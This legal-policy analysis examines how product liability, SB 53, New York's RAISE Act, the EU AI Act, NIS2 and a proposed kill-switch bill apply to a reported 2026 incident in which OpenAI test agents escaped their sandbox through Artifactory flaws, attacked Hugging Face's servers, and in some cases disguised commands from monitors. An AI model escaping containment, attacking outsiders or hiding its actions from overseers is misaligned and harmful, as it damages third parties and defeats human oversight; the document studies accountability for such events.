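The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. A company also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage.

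Hugging Face could not use these rules to claim for its servers, because the directive gives the right to compensation to individuals, not companies. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, except for property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If an escaped agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim. If it disrupted a hospital, the hospital could not claim for its own costs, but a patient injured as a result could.

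Even an individual would struggle to claim under the directive for the July attack, because the attack came too early for the directive to apply and OpenAI had never marketed the research model that caused most of the damage. In future cases, the directive might also not cover a lab that tests an unreleased model only on its own machines.

European companies have to rely mainly on national laws about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people and companies harmed by AI prove such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Some national laws allow broader recovery for financial loss than California's does. France's Civil Code requires anyone whose fault damages another to repair the damage, with no general exception for financial loss. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so French law could apply if a court found that enough of the harm had occurred in France.

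### The maker of the package software

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, OpenAI could try to pass some of the cost to JFrog, whose Artifactory software let the agents out. An expert quoted by the Independent Tribune compared such cases to one in which a homeowner sues a shop over a faulty product and the shop then sues the manufacturer. Hugging Face could also sue JFrog directly.

Neither claim would be easy to win. Almost all complicated software has flaws, so a flaw alone does not prove carelessness. Hugging Face would have to show that JFrog should have found this one before an attacker did. Its case might have been stronger over the flaw that agents used in June, when Artifactory accepted a forged credential and returned a genuine one with administrator powers. A jury could understand that failure without much technical help. But OpenAI had closed that route by the time of the July escape,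 which relied on another flaw that JFrog had not known about.

JFrog could also object that OpenAI had relied on a package store to help contain its agents. That objection helps JFrog, but perhaps only to a limited extent, because its customers reasonably expect a package store to resist attackers, whether they are people or agents.

The usual alternatives to a negligence claim are also limited. American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, but it generally covers only injuries and damage to other property. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly rules out civil claims for negligent software design. Like most software contracts, OpenAI's licence probably limits what the company could recover from JFrog.

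A lawsuit over the CrowdStrike outage suggests that those obstacles don't always protect a software supplier. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue a claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike over the faulty update that had grounded its flights. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have caught the error by testing the update on a single computer. But Delta was CrowdStrike's customer and could point to a simple test that the company had skipped. Hugging Face would be suing JFrog as a stranger, over a flaw that nobody is known to have found before OpenAI's agents did.

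The new European directive is tougher on suppliers. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a lack of security updates can make software defective. An individual harmed by a future escape might therefore have a claim against a company in JFrog's position, but a harmed company like Hugging Face would still have to prove fault under national law.

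## What statutes already require of each party

Legislators can assign containment duties in advance, whereas a court could decide who should have contained the July agents only after the damage was done. So far, most of the duties legislators have given AI labs concern disclosure. No American statute in force in early December 2026 plainly requires a lab to keep an agent inside its test environment. The European Union requires more of cloud providers than the United States does. A small tenant like the owner of the CyberGym application probably falls outside almost all of these laws.

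### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main AI safety law and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. OpenAI almost certainly qualifies.

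Such a company must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. So the research model behind most of the July attack was not exempt just because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

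SB 53 lets each lab decide what its framework promises. The framework must describe the lab's approach to ten subjects, but the law does not specify how to build a sandbox or whether a test may have internet access. If OpenAI's framework promised isolated testing, breaking that promise could violate the statute. Promising less would therefore reduce a lab's risk of a violation.

The framework also needs to address only catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition mentions models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, so legislators had evidently thought about events like July's, but on a far larger scale.

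SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Hugging Face could not use the law to recover its losses, though the law does not affect its other claims.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Labs design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what the labs report. This is sensible when nobody is sure which rules would work, but it depends on the state learning about the incidents that matter.

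### Why OpenAI did not have to report the breach

A lab must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a lab loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
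- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The first three kinds are easy to rule out because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth is less clear. The statute excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on specified software, not deception of OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. After Snow testified, Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had disguised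 their commands, so a regulator could now argue that the agents were trying to deceive OpenAI's monitors. The regulator would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. Snow's answer was probably right given what the state knew in early August, but it is less certain today.

A report might not have helped Hugging Face anyway. If the 15-day reporting period had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff traced a network scan to the agents, the deadline would have been 12 July, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The deadline is 24 hours only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office may share them with other parts of government, but SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the victim.

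Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, so Hugging Face or Modal could have used it. The office must review reports from labs but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is fair, since labs get phishing emails and lose laptops like any other business. But SB 53 was intended to gather evidence about dangerous AI, and it did not require a report on the year's most informative accident. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them.

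### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators originally wanted labs to report more. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* describes the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, which required labs to report an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The listed incidents included a model acting without a user's request and a loss of human control. A spokesman for the bill's Senate author said the bill could cover events that had not yet led to harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July breach under that wording.

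Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Large labs will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The amended definition of a reportable incident closely follows California's, so the July breach would probably fall outside it too. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duty on OpenAI in July and still imposes none in early December.

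### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that supply general-purpose AI models and imposes extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The supplier of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI identified its agents, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them.

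The security duty mainly protects the model from thieves and intruders. The duty to reduce systemic risks comes closer to containment, because it covers risks during a model's development as well as after its release. A code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks to assess, and OpenAI signed it.

The code also sets clearer deadlines than the act. A company that signed it should report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July. The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but it is unclear, as it is under American negligence law, whether having to rebuild servers counts.

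The bigger difficulty is that the act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It does cover tests in real-world conditions, but that seems to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed test. The act would therefore not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product, so OpenAI's European duties probably applied to it if it was on sale in Europe.

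According to KQED, OpenAI described the unreleased model as the more capable of the two involved in the attack, so it is strange that the other is easier to regulate. The exclusion for prototypes has a good purpose, since companies and universities should be able to experiment without treating each prototype as a product. But it fits poorly when a prototype can attack outsiders before it is sold.

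### Cloud providers

Modal's clearest statutory duties would come from the EU's NIS2 Directive, the bloc's main cybersecurity law for important services. It generally covers cloud providers with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover, including foreign companies that offer services in the EU. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

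NIS2 requires a provider to manage the risks to its systems, with measures that include access control, incident handling and checks on suppliers. The measures must limit the effects of incidents on the provider's customers and "on other services", so the provider must also consider companies like Hugging Face that are not its customers. A European regulator could cite those words when asking why a provider's default left customers' applications open, or why it took days to close a container. But NIS2 does not specifically require a login on every public address, and it gives the victim of an attack no right to order a shutdown.

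A provider must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. An incident can count as significant if it could cause considerable damage to others, even if the provider loses nothing. More detailed rules for cloud companies focus on outages and compromised data, so Modal could argue that the takeover of one customer's container did not qualify. Those rules also require providers to log inbound and outbound network traffic where appropriate. Such a log might have helped identify OpenAI sooner by showing who connected to the customer's container.

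The United States has no general equivalent. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require many companies to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. The duty starts only once the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the rule does not seem to be in force yet. Publicly traded companies must disclose material cyber incidents to investors, but that rule protects shareholders and would not apply to a privately held provider.

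American proposals to make providers identify their customers have not become law either. A provider that stores personal data for a customer usually has to tell the customer if someone steals the data. These American duties all concern disclosure, and a company could meet them all without shutting down an attacker's container.

### Tenants

Every US state requires organisations to notify people when someone steals certain personal data about them, usually sensitive data such as a Social Security number together with a name. California gives businesses 30 days from discovering the breach to do this.

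California's definition of personal data also includes an email address together with a password that opens an online account. A benchmark application might hold no personal data, but the agents found credentials for an email account in the tenant's container. The tenant may have had to notify the account's owner if that was someone else, but there was probably nobody to notify if the account was the tenant's own. Either way, the law would not have required a warning to Hugging Face, which was under attack from the container but had no data in it.

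California also requires businesses to take reasonable care of the personal data they hold. This duty could indirectly have required a login, but only to protect anyone whose password was stored in the container. A tenant whose container held no personal data would not have had this duty.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in Europe. From December 2027 manufacturers will have to supply products with secure default settings, the principle at issue in the missing login. The act would probably not help here, because it covers products supplied commercially, and a research group that publishes a free benchmark is not normally doing that. It also mostly leaves out stand-alone online services, and the tenant was running a service. NIS2 covers some larger research organisations that aim to commercialise their work, but it leaves out universities unless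 a member state includes them.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to cover JFrog, because companies install its Artifactory software on their own machines. Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report a flaw to European authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. JFrog heard about the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July, two months before the requirement began. A prompt report might have warned other Artifactory users, but the agents returned to the internet through a different flaw that JFrog did not yet know about.

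A student who leaves an application open faces little risk of a regulator's fine, and with good reason. Regulators could not inspect every hobby project, and a heavy compliance burden would drive out small researchers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require certain companies to be able to stop their AI systems running, cut off users, and shut the systems down completely. The companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or stop the system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

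The bill covers an AI system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Ignoring an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. SB 53's maximum penalty for a missed report is $1 million.

The bill fits the breach poorly. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July agents were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out this problem and noted that OpenAI had not released one of the models. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, so it might never meet the revenue requirement.

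A regulator could counter that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But OpenAI would have a good reply, because the exclusion also mentions "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, which may explain why it treats testing as the safe part of an AI system's life. Congress could fix the problem by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a system affects anything outside the test.

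*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to AI that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader in one respect, because it counts a loss of control as an incident no matter how little damage results. If Congress removed the exclusion for tests, a modest break-in could therefore trigger a report.

A shutdown power would have had limited use before 20 July, because OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face and the government could not have known whom to order. It might have helped afterwards, since OpenAI found a version of the research model still running on 29 July. An order would also require the company to preserve its records and notify the system's users, but not to notify the people whose servers the system had attacked.

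The bill would not cover Modal's role in July. Some large cloud providers that sell access to AI models might be covered, but only if they could switch off the model, and the container on Modal was only relaying the agents' commands and traffic. The bill also exempts organisations that offer AI only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, and they still had not by early December.

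### Other proposals since July

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, could limit what states may require. According to Broadband Breakfast, the version they introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under that version, California might be unable to close the gap in SB 53's reporting rules. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws offering more protection than the federal rules, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

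California has gone further than Congress since the breach, though mostly on auditing. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The state has until 2029 to set up the register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These laws may produce better auditors, but they do not appear to require a lab to hire one to inspect its sandbox.

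Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the shutdown requirement from the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them as state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and development, wider incident reporting, and "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

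These proposals would fill much of the gap for labs, because they apply before release and rely less on each company's own promises. But they are recommendations, and most would presumably need legislation. The governor's summary focuses on AI developers and includes no duties for a provider or tenant whose machine an agent takes over.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It suggested requiring labs to monitor advanced models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. OpenAI had already promised to do much of this, so the rule would require less new work from it than from a competitor that had not started. The suggestion is still good, because it addresses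 the period in which the July agents escaped.

### Which duties have an owner

The table below applies statutes in force in early December 2026 to an attack like July's on another company. It leaves out general negligence law, although California has written that into its Civil Code. "Partly covered" means a statute covers only some companies, models or losses. No cell qualifies as fully covered.

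| Duty | Lab | Compute provider | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent escape or takeover | **Partly covered.** SB 53 enforces a large lab's own promises about catastrophic risk; the EU's duties mostly concern models on the market | **Partly covered.** NIS2 requires risk management in the EU; no general US rule | **Partly covered.** Reasonable security for personal data only |
| Stop and report | **Partly covered.** Reports of the gravest incidents in California and of serious ones in the EU; no American duty to shut down | **Partly covered.** NIS2 requires incident handling and reports; US rules mostly concern stolen data | **Partly covered.** Notice to people whose personal data was stolen; no duty to shut down |
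| Compensate the victim | **Partly covered.** Computer crime laws allow civil claims, but only over knowing or intentional access | **Empty** | **Empty** |
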